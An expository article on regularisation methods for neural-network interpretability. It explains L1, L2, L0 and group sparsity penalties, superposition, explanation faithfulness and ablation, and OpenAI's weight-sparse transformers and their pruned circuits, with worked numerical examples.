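# Regularising neural networks for interpretability: sparsity, disentanglement and attention

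## What regularisation constrains and what makes a network interpretable

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's error on a batch of examples (the task loss) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The task loss does not reward a network for being easy to understand. Regularising for interpretability means changing the training objective so that, among the many settings of the weights that perform about equally well, training favours those that are easier to understand. Researchers have mostly tried this by forcing weights or internal signals to zero, by separating the independent properties of the data inside a compressed code, and by shaping the attention layers of language models.

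Regularisation was in use before it was applied to interpretability. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, defines it as any change to a learning algorithm meant to lower its error on new data but not on the training data. People also use the same methods to make networks easier to interpret, and often accept somewhat worse performance in return.

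### A penalty and the limit behind it

The regularised objective is

L(θ) + λ · R(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L is the task loss, R is the penalty (a number that grows as the network moves away from the desired shape) and λ is the penalty strength. At λ = 0 training is ordinary. As λ rises, training gives up more task performance to make R smaller. The usual choices of R for weights are the sum of their squares, which shrinks them, and the sum of their absolute values, the L1 penalty, which drives some of them exactly to zero.

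One can also impose a limit by minimising L(θ) subject to R(θ) ≤ k. The textbook chapter shows how this relates to adding a penalty. It starts with L(θ) + λ(R(θ) − k), where λ rises whenever R(θ) exceeds k and falls whenever R(θ) is below it. If λ settles at some value and is fixed there, −λk is a constant that doesn't affect which θ is optimal, which leaves the regularised objective L(θ) + λR(θ). A penalty therefore acts like a limit of unstated size. A larger λ means a tighter limit, but k can't be determined from λ alone because the relation between them depends on the task loss. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, similarly describes the sum-of-squares penalty as a rough cap on the size of the weights.

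This equivalence is only reliable when L and R are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a simple counterexample. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90°, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The cosine falls as x grows, so the answer is the largest x that the limit allows, 30°. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c · sin x, and no value of c gives 30°. For any c below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where the sine is twice the limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at 0°, which is well within the limit but gives the largest possible cosine.

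Even where a suitable penalty strength exists, finding it takes extra training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to end up with at least half its parameters at zero. Searching for the right strength by bisection took seven complete runs, while a method that adjusted λ during training could do it in one. *Dive into Deep Learning*, however, calls penalties much more robust in practice than exact satisfaction, and notes that the exact approach loses many of its attractions when the problem is non-convex. The two positions partly agree, since Ramirez and colleagues exempt soft preferences from their criticism. A penalty is fine for a wish such as "somewhat sparser", but it makes sense to impose a specific target such as "one weight in a thousand" directly.

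In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of nonzero weights directly. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, so they had no penalty strength λ to tune. *Regularization for Deep Learning* gives another reason to enforce limits directly. A penalty on the size of the weights can trap training in a state with "dead units", whose incoming and outgoing weights are all so small that they contribute almost nothing. A limit doesn't constantly push weights toward zero, because it shrinks them only when they exceed it.

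### What the penalty acts on

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Neurons that work side by side form a layer.

The regularisation term R can be a function of the weights or the activations. Goodfellow and his co-authors illustrate the difference by multiplying a matrix of mostly zeros by a full vector, and a full matrix by a vector with only two nonzero entries out of six. In a network with sparse weights, each neuron has the same few connections whatever the input. In a network with sparse activations, few neurons are active on any one example, but different neurons are active on different examples, and each may still connect to every neuron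 in the next layer.

A penalty on weights restricts the parameters directly. A penalty on activations restricts them only through what they compute, which in the chapter's words "indirectly imposes a complicated penalty on the model parameters". The same holds for a penalty on attention or on a latent code (the short list of numbers into which an autoencoder compresses its input before reconstructing it). A zero weight is therefore zero for every input, but a neuron that was inactive on the training data may activate on a new input.

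Most of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which contains the neurons and processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream after any layer equals the initial token vectors plus the outputs of all the blocks so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

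An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position available to it and divides by √d, where d is the length of the query. These are the scores s₁, s₂ and so on. The softmax function turns them into attention weights,

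aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and the head's output is the weighted average Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ of the value vectors, which a last matrix maps back into the residual stream.

In the text "The cat sat", an attention head computing its output at "sat" might give scores of 1 to "The", 2 to "cat" and 0 to "sat" itself. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the words' value vectors are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the output is (0.76, 0.33), most of which comes from "cat". If the value vector of "cat" were (0, 0) instead, two thirds of the attention would go to a position that contributes nothing to the output, which is one reason researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a prediction.

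Attention weights are never negative and always sum to one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a constraint on how a model may weigh its inputs, alongside methods that cap the L1 norm of those weights. The softmax in the architecture guarantees this constraint for every possible θ, without a penalty term. Attention is regularised only when the objective includes a term computed from the attention weights, such as a penalty for spreading them widely or for departing from the words that human annotators marked as important. An L1 penalty on the attention weights would have no effect on training, because their absolute values always sum to one and the penalty would only add a constant to the loss.

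### Why ordinary training gives unreadable networks

If each neuron stood for one thing, a person could label the network neuron by neuron. Some neurons do, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, mention neurons in image classifiers that fire for both cat faces and cars. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes a neuron in a language model that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context.

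The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by having features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to analyse completely. Each network was trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list, applying a ReLU at the output. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each feature was present. When all five were always present, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

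A network can store two features in one dimension by representing the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If only the first is present, with strength 0.8, the stored number is 0.8. The network correctly recovers the first feature as ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and the second as ReLU(−0.8) = 0. If the second is also present, with strength 0.5, the stored number is 0.3, and the network recovers 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. Whether sharing the dimension is worthwhile depends on how often both features are present. If each is present a tenth of the time, independently, both are present in one input out of a hundred.

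Elhage and colleagues describe storing more features than dimensions as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it causes. In a purely linear network, the interference always outweighs the benefit, so the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. A ReLU shifts the balance towards storing more because it removes negative interference when only one feature is active. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces have room for many more features.

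If this account is right, an efficient network will have unreadable neurons, and a regulariser has to make it less efficient for concepts to share neurons. Gao and colleagues argue for sparse weights because a neuron that can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream cannot easily spread a concept over many channels.

Whether the superposition account holds for large models is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition "a hypothesis, not an established fact" in language models, and cite work by Lecomte and others showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

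Ordinary networks may also be easier to interpret than people assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects ("The parents … are"). About 200 MLP neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour, which is roughly as few parts as researchers need when they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into cleaner features. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the output of the MLP block, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. The researchers argue that the nonlinear function encourages features to line up with individual neurons because it acts on each neuron separately, and that this pressure is absent after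 the mixing. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Anyone who trains a network to be sparse should therefore compare it with an ordinary network studied by the best current method, since a weak comparison would overstate the regulariser's benefit.

### Small, nameable, faithful

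"Interpretable" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a network can be interpretable in one sense but not in another. One meaning is that few parts are involved. This property is the easiest to measure and the one that a sparsity penalty targets most directly. Gao and colleagues measure it by counting the connections in a circuit, a small part of the network that suffices for one behaviour. They call that count "only a proxy for interpretability", and spent about a working day on each of three circuits to find out what the parts did.

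Interpretability can mean that each part of a network has a meaning we can name, such as "this neuron fires after an opening quotation mark". Having few parts does not ensure this. Räuker and colleagues cite one study in which the neurons left after compression were easier to interpret, and another that found no gain from removing weights.

Interpretability can also mean that an explanation is faithful, i.e. that it reflects what the model actually computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people find convincing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts reasoning the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation. Faithfulness alone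 isn't enough either. Räuker and colleagues observe that the most accurate explanation of a network would be a printout of its parameters, which nobody could read.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Testing whether it improves their decisions doesn't show that it reflects how the system reached its answer, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. They also warn against trusting a model because its designers call it inherently interpretable, since that claim needs the same tests as any other. Regularised networks need these tests too, because a low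 penalty shows only that training made some quantity small, not that the resulting explanation is true.

The basic way to check an explanation of a network is ablation, which means removing or freezing part of the model or its input and seeing how the output changes. If a neuron detects dogs, switching it off should make the network worse at recognising dogs and leave most other things alone. If an explanation highlights words, researchers can erase those words and see whether the prediction changes. The simplest way to remove a neuron is to set its activation to zero, but the activation may never be zero in normal operation, and the rest of the network may then work badly for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Many researchers prefer mean ablation, which freezes the activation at its average over a dataset.

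Ablation gives two scores for a circuit. In an invented example, the model's preference for the right answer, m, is 4.0 when the model is intact and 0 when everything is ablated. If m is 3.6 when everything outside the circuit is ablated, the circuit alone recovers 3.6/4.0, or 90%, of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues call this fraction faithfulness. If m is 0.4 when only the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model recovers 10% of the behaviour, and this fraction is the completeness score. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Both scores are needed to show that the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

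An explanation can score well and still be wrong. When two neurons do the same job, ablating either one alone may change very little, so both look useless. Mean ablation is also fairly lenient. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to pass a test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that a perfectly faithful explanation is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Researchers have not settled on how to do this. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

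## Choosing a sparsity penalty for the weights

The most direct way to get a network with few parts is to penalise its weights. The main candidates are L2 (the sum of squared weights), L1 (the sum of absolute weights), L0 (the number of nonzero weights) and group penalties, which treat several weights as a unit. The differences are easiest to see by considering one weight at a time.

### What each penalty does to one weight

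In this example, the task loss for each weight w is ½(w − t)², where the target t is the value w would take without a penalty. The example uses three weights, with targets of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1, and a penalty strength λ of 0.2.

With the L2 penalty written as ½λw², the slope of the objective is (w − t) + λw. Setting the slope to zero gives w = t/(1 + λ), so all three weights shrink by a factor of 1.2, to 0.75, 0.25 and −0.08. No value of λ makes any of them exactly zero, because the penalty's push towards zero is proportional to w.

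The L1 penalty, λ|w|, pushes a nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, λ, whatever the weight's size. For positive w, the slope of the total loss is (w − t) + λ, so the minimum is at w = t − λ if that number is positive. Negative targets work the same way with the signs reversed. When t lies between −λ and λ, the task loss pulls the weight away from zero too weakly to overcome the penalty, so the minimum is exactly zero. The three weights become 0.7, 0.1 and 0.

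The L0 penalty adds a fixed λ for each nonzero weight. The total loss for a nonzero weight is lowest when it equals its target t, which leaves only the penalty λ, while a weight of zero has a loss of ½t². Keeping the weight gives a lower loss when ½t² > λ, or |t| > √(2λ), which is about 0.63 here. Setting the three weights to zero would give losses of 0.405, 0.045 and 0.005, so only the 0.9 weight stays nonzero, and it keeps its full value.

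| Penalty | Rule for the weight | t = 0.9 | t = 0.3 | t = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | t/(1 + λ) | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| L1 | move t towards zero by λ, stop at zero | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| L0 | keep t if ½t² > λ, otherwise zero | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The same λ can be more severe under one penalty than under another. L0 with a strength of 0.04 removes the third weight and leaves the other two, 0.9 and 0.3, unchanged. L1 can also keep only those two, but removing the third requires a strength of at least 0.1, which shrinks each of the others by at least 0.1.

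These rules describe the exact minimum, which plain gradient descent on an L1 penalty tends to miss. If the penalty moves a weight by 0.002 at each step, a weight of 0.001 goes to −0.001 and then back. Implementations therefore apply the L1 rule after each gradient step, or set weights with magnitude below a small threshold to zero.

### Why L2 has no preferred axes

A neuron with incoming weights (1, 0) depends only on the first input, while a neuron with weights (0.71, 0.71) mixes two inputs equally. The first neuron is easier to interpret, but an L2 penalty doesn't favour it because both weight vectors have an L2 norm of about 1. An L1 penalty does favour it, because its L1 norm is 1 and the second neuron's is about 1.4.

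Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that rotating the inputs does not change the predictions of logistic regression trained with an L2 penalty. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of inputs, and rotating the weights in the same way as the inputs leaves both the weighted sums and the sum of squared weights unchanged. The rotated weights may, however, mix every input. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) notes that an L1 penalty is unchanged when the inputs are reordered, but not under rotations in general.

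The choice of penalty affects accuracy as well as readability. Ng showed that the number of training examples needed with L1 grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. For any method unaffected by rotating the inputs, such as L2, there is a problem with a single relevant input that requires a number of examples at least proportional to the number of inputs. In Ng's experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input, L1 kept the error low even with 1,000 inputs, while the error with L2 rapidly approached 50%, no better than chance.

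An L1 penalty favours weights that are sparse along the layer's existing axes. If the inputs are genes or laboratory tests, we know what each axis represents before training starts. The axes of a hidden layer may have no known meaning, in which case sparse weights connect a small number of units that nobody can yet interpret.

### Making a count trainable

The L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero weights, most closely matches the goal of having few parts, but gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The penalty is flat except for a jump at zero, so its slope doesn't show which way to change a weight. Trying every pattern of zeros is also impractical for large networks, because n weights have 2ⁿ possible patterns.

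Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got around this with random gates. They multiplied each weight by a gate z between 0 and 1 and trained the probability that the gate is open. At each training step the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

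where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, α is a learned number that sets how open the gate tends to be, and β controls how often the gate lands near its extremes. The second line stretches s slightly beyond the range and then clips it, so that the gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gates of 0, 0.5 and 1.

The probability that a gate isn't zero is sigmoid(log α + 2.4β), which is 0.77 in this example. The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of nonzero weights. It changes smoothly with α, so gradient descent can lower it. After training, the method computes each gate from α alone, without randomness, and any gate with α below about 0.09 stays at zero. A gate can also settle at a fraction such as 0.5, but the weight it multiplies can double to compensate without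 raising the penalty, so the penalty doesn't shrink the weights that remain.

Louizos and his co-authors designed their gates to make networks faster and better at generalising, and engineers have since used them to make networks easier to interpret. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses them to prune a network that models how a material responds to force, on the grounds that many active parameters make the learned response harder to interpret. It draws the gates randomly only in the first pass of training, then computes them without noise.

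Gao and colleagues imposed a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights after each training step, which requires no gates. In the example above, keeping the two largest weights leaves 0.9, 0.3 and 0, with no shrinkage. A zeroed weight can return only if a single step makes it larger than the smallest weight kept.

### Removing whole inputs and neurons

Zeros scattered over a weight matrix may leave every input in use somewhere. To remove an input altogether, all the weights that leave it have to reach zero together. A group penalty achieves this by adding up the lengths of groups of weights,

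R = Σ ‖w_g‖

where ‖w_g‖ is the square root of the sum of squares within group g. To find its effect, let a group have the target vector t and hold the length of w fixed. The task loss is then lowest when w points in the same direction as t. Only the length remains to be chosen, and that is the L1 problem again: the length of the group falls by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.2, a group with targets (0.3, −0.1) has a length of 0.32 and shrinks to (0.11, −0.04). Its second weight survives, although L1 would have removed it. A group with targets (0.15, −0.1) has a length of 0.18 and disappears. Gates can do the same job if all the weights in a group share one, and Louizos and colleagues used one gate per input neuron in their experiments.

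In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) put a square matrix B in front of an ordinary network and applied group penalties to both the columns and the rows of B. Column j holds all the weights on input j, so a zero column removes that input. Each row is one weighted combination of inputs, so a zero row removes that combination. During training they also set rows and columns to zero when their norms fell below a threshold.

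On a dataset for predicting how many comments a blog post will receive, the method kept about 31 of 280 inputs and combined them into 11 numbers. Its prediction error was 0.36, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary network. The reduction was much smaller on images, where the network kept 457 of 784 pixels for handwritten digits and 716 for pictures of clothing. Tan and colleagues point out that single pixels carry little information and that the useful features are combinations of them. A group penalty on inputs can select a small set only when the task can be done with that few inputs.

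Other recent networks apply penalties to parts that people are meant to interpret. In *A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a group penalty to remove whole feature extractors, each of which is a pattern of weights over an image or other array. The remaining extractors highlighted the mouth, cheeks and eyes when the task was to decide whether a face was smiling, and mainly the mouth when it was to decide whether the mouth was closed. In *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) applied an L1 penalty to masks that pick out groups of patient features, such as high glucose together with a high body mass index. After training converged, they rounded the masks to zeros and ones and trained the rest of the network a little longer so that it could adjust.

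### A sparse final layer, tested on people

One can also make only the last layer of a trained network sparse. That layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features from the layers below. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) replaces it with a layer trained under an elastic net, a penalty that combines L1 and L2. With the features fixed, training this layer is a convex problem, so the usual theory of penalties applies in full.

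On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate classifier, compared with 2,048 in the ordinary layer. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2% in the main comparison. It fell further on a ten-class set of scenes, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

Reading only the largest weights of an ordinary layer is not a substitute for using a sparse one. In a film-review classifier, the five features with the largest weights in the ordinary layer gave 53% accuracy on their own, close to guessing, while the full layer gave 92%. In the sparse layer, the five features with the largest weights gave 90%, the same as the whole layer.

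Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict what the model would do. Annotators saw pictures of five features the model used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three photographs best matched the class. An answer counted as correct if the model also ranked that photograph highest. Annotators were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, where guessing would give 33.3%. The result held whether or not the photograph belonged to the class, so people were predicting the model's behaviour and not just recognising objects.

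The sparse layer also exposed a fault in a detector of toxic comments. Other researchers had retrained the detector to stop treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity, but in the sparse version such words were prominent among the features that counted against toxicity. Wong and colleagues confirmed the fault by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments. In the three examples they print, the toxicity score fell, as the weights predicted. The drops were small, between 0.03 and 0.06, but enough to take each score from just above the threshold of 0.5 to just below it.

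This evidence concerns only the last layer. The sparse and ordinary layers used the same features, so the computation that produces those features was as hard to follow as before. Many of the features were also hard to picture, so the main examples came from networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, whose features tend to look more familiar.

### How sparsity penalties go wrong

L1 shrinks the weights it keeps. In the worked example, the largest weight fell from 0.9 to 0.7. A reader who takes the size of a weight as the importance of an input will therefore underestimate the importance of the remaining inputs, and the error is proportionally largest for weak inputs. A common remedy is to use L1 only to select the weights, then retrain the selected weights without the penalty.

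In ReLU networks, training can also lower the penalty without removing any weights. Because ReLU(4x) = 4 · ReLU(x), a neuron with one incoming weight of 4 and one outgoing weight of 0.25 contributes 0.25 · ReLU(4x) = ReLU(x), the same as if both weights were 1. Changing both weights to 1 cuts the L1 penalty from 4.25 to 2 and the sum of squares from about 16 to 2, but the function stays the same and no weight becomes zero. *Path-SGD* (2015) describes this rescaling for any neuron in a ReLU network. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks via Weight Scale Shifting Invariant* (2020) adds that in deep networks one layer's weights can grow with almost no rise in the L2 penalty, because the weights in other layers can shrink to compensate.

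Rescaling also changes the effect of the penalties. For incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, ½(u² + v²) is at least |uv|, with equality when u and v have the same size. Once training has balanced the layers, L2 therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the neuron's strength |uv|. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* (2023) derives the version for many inputs, a group penalty with one group per neuron. L2 can therefore remove whole neurons from such a network, but it doesn't produce sparse connections within the remaining neurons. An L1 penalty on both layers becomes a penalty on the square root of the neuron's strength, by a result in *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020).

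A falling penalty is therefore poor evidence of sparsity, and the number of zero weights is a better measure. Rescaling doesn't change that number, so it doesn't affect the L0 penalty. It does affect methods that keep only the largest weights, because rescaling a neuron changes how its weights rank.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If two inputs are identical and their weights must sum to 0.6, then (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.6) give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty. If the inputs are nearly identical, small random variations in the data determine which one keeps a nonzero weight, and a reader may conclude that the other is irrelevant. The sum of squared weights is smallest for (0.3, 0.3), so the L2 part of an elastic net tends to keep both inputs.

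Qasim and Javed (2026), in *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks*, warn that L1 becomes unstable when inputs are strongly correlated. This instability won't show up in prediction error. In their simulations with 2,000 inputs, of which 100 mattered, L1 and the elastic net had almost the same error at correlations of both 0.25 and 0.75. Qasim and Javed did not measure which inputs the networks kept.

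Repeating the selection is more informative. Tan and colleagues trained their network ten times to predict cognitive test scores from 192 genes in 295 samples. The average run kept 139 genes, but only 64 genes appeared in all ten runs. Even agreement between runs doesn't prove that an input matters. In the researchers' own significance test, 14 of those 64 genes had p-values above 0.05, including three with a p-value of 1.

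Having few weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain what they do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse language models can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models. The other weights remain unexplained, and a single weight can do something different in each of many circuits.

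### Choosing the strength

The usual way to choose λ is to train at a range of values, count the nonzero weights at each, and plot held-out loss against that count. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) also plots each weight as λ varies, which shows the order in which inputs drop out.

The table shows such a sweep under L1 for the three weights from the beginning. The last column gives the loss after retraining the remaining weights without the penalty.

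| λ | Weights | Nonzero | Loss | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85, 0.25, −0.05 | 3 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 2 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Before retraining, the loss rises steadily with each removal, mostly because the penalty also shrinks the remaining weights. After retraining, removing the first two of the three weights barely raises the loss, and only removing the last one raises it sharply. Someone relying on a plot made without retraining would therefore choose a denser network than necessary.

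The rule for choosing the penalty strength should be set before anyone looks at the explanations, since it is otherwise easy to choose the strength that gives the most appealing ones. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. Qasim and Javed instead chose the strength with the lowest error in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Choosing the lowest error suits someone who wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't take sparsity into account and can leave many weights that contribute very little.

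The computation a sweep needs depends on how much of the network the penalty covers. Wong and colleagues could fit an ImageNet final layer across the whole range of strengths within hours on one graphics processor. For a full network, each strength needs a separate training run, and some runs are worth repeating from different random starts because the problem isn't convex. If the desired number of weights is known in advance, setting a fixed limit or adjusting the strength automatically during training avoids most of this work.

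Each added penalty brings another strength to tune, which enlarges the search. Tan and colleagues tuned four strengths one after another, starting with the penalty on combinations of inputs and holding those not yet tuned at zero. With ten candidate values for each strength, this takes 40 runs instead of 10,000, but it may miss a better set of strengths. Chen and colleagues derived the relative sizes of their three penalties from a bound on the prediction error, so they had only one overall strength to tune.

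## Training a language model with mostly zero weights and checking its circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made whole language models sparse instead of just the last layer. They then searched the models for the circuits behind 20 simple behaviours and explained three in detail. The circuits were small and readable, but a later replication showed that this kind of search can also return small, readable circuits that the model doesn't use.

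### Training under a fixed limit

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learned from Python code that larger OpenAI models had written. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, where a channel is one coordinate of the vector at each token position.

After each training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, so that every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero weights. This limit also applies to the biases and the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Training starts with a dense network, and the limit tightens steadily over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Training can therefore explore many more connections than the final network keeps. The sparsest models end up with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

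Gao and colleagues had to raise the learning rate as the number of nonzero weights fell; otherwise, reducing the number gradually brought no benefit. Training was unstable unless they capped the size of the gradients. They also kept at least four nonzero weights on each neuron so that fewer neurons would die, but they came to doubt this rule because it made the loss worse and may have preserved useless neurons. At every level of sparsity, the random gates of Louizos and his co-authors did slightly worse than keeping the largest weights. Under a strong penalty, the gates often switched off every weight in the model.

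Two other design choices make the models easier to interpret. At most points, the network keeps only the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. A separate dense table scores each possible next token from the latest token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

### Pruning the model to a circuit

In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python code. In one task, it has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to follow a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

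A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues froze the model's weights and gave every node a switch. A node that is switched off always outputs its average activation over the pretraining data. The search then minimises

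task loss + c · (number of nodes switched on)

where c sets how much each node costs. This is an L0 penalty again, but it acts on the parts of a finished network. It has the same lack of a useful slope, so the method uses the real on–off switch to compute the output and the slope of a smooth curve to decide how to change it.

The search ends with the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15. At that loss, the right token typically gets a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15). The method also rescales and shifts the circuit's final scores, because pruning leaves them badly calibrated. The researchers retuned the search settings over 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

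### Two circuits explained

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, lists the circuit's main parts: five residual channels, two neurons in the first MLP block, and one attention head that uses one channel for queries and keys and another for values.

The two neurons process the opening quotation mark. One is active for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, the attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is a constant positive number, so the head attends most to the position with the largest key, which is the opening mark. It copies the value from there to the last position,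 where a positive number favours a double mark and a negative number favours a single one.

Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 3 at the opening mark and 0 at the 20 other tokens. Leaving out the division by √d, the scores are 6 and 0. Since e⁶ is about 403 and e⁰ is 1, the opening mark gets 403/423, or 95%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for other tokens, the output is 0.95 for a double mark and −0.95 for a single one. With 200 other tokens, the opening mark would get only 67% of the attention, but the output would still have the right sign.

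The models still did the tasks when Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the relevant circuit at its average, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit's nodes. The two neurons and two attention channels in the string circuit have 41 edges in all, and the circuit uses 9 of them, which leaves little room for these parts to do anything else. Throughout the pretraining data, one node in the circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this node as a good example, and other nodes had less consistent meanings.

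A second circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so its output is the average of a signal that marks open brackets. Another head applies a threshold, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model is likely to close only one bracket by mistake.

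As predicted, the unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. It also made the opposite mistake when the researchers put an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list. These predictions are the best evidence that the explanation is right, because they concern the whole model's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

The bracket circuit is much less isolated than the string circuit. The six channels in the explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of the explanation add 1,217. The researchers could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. They chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, so it is unclear how readable the other 17 circuits are.

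### What sparsity buys and costs

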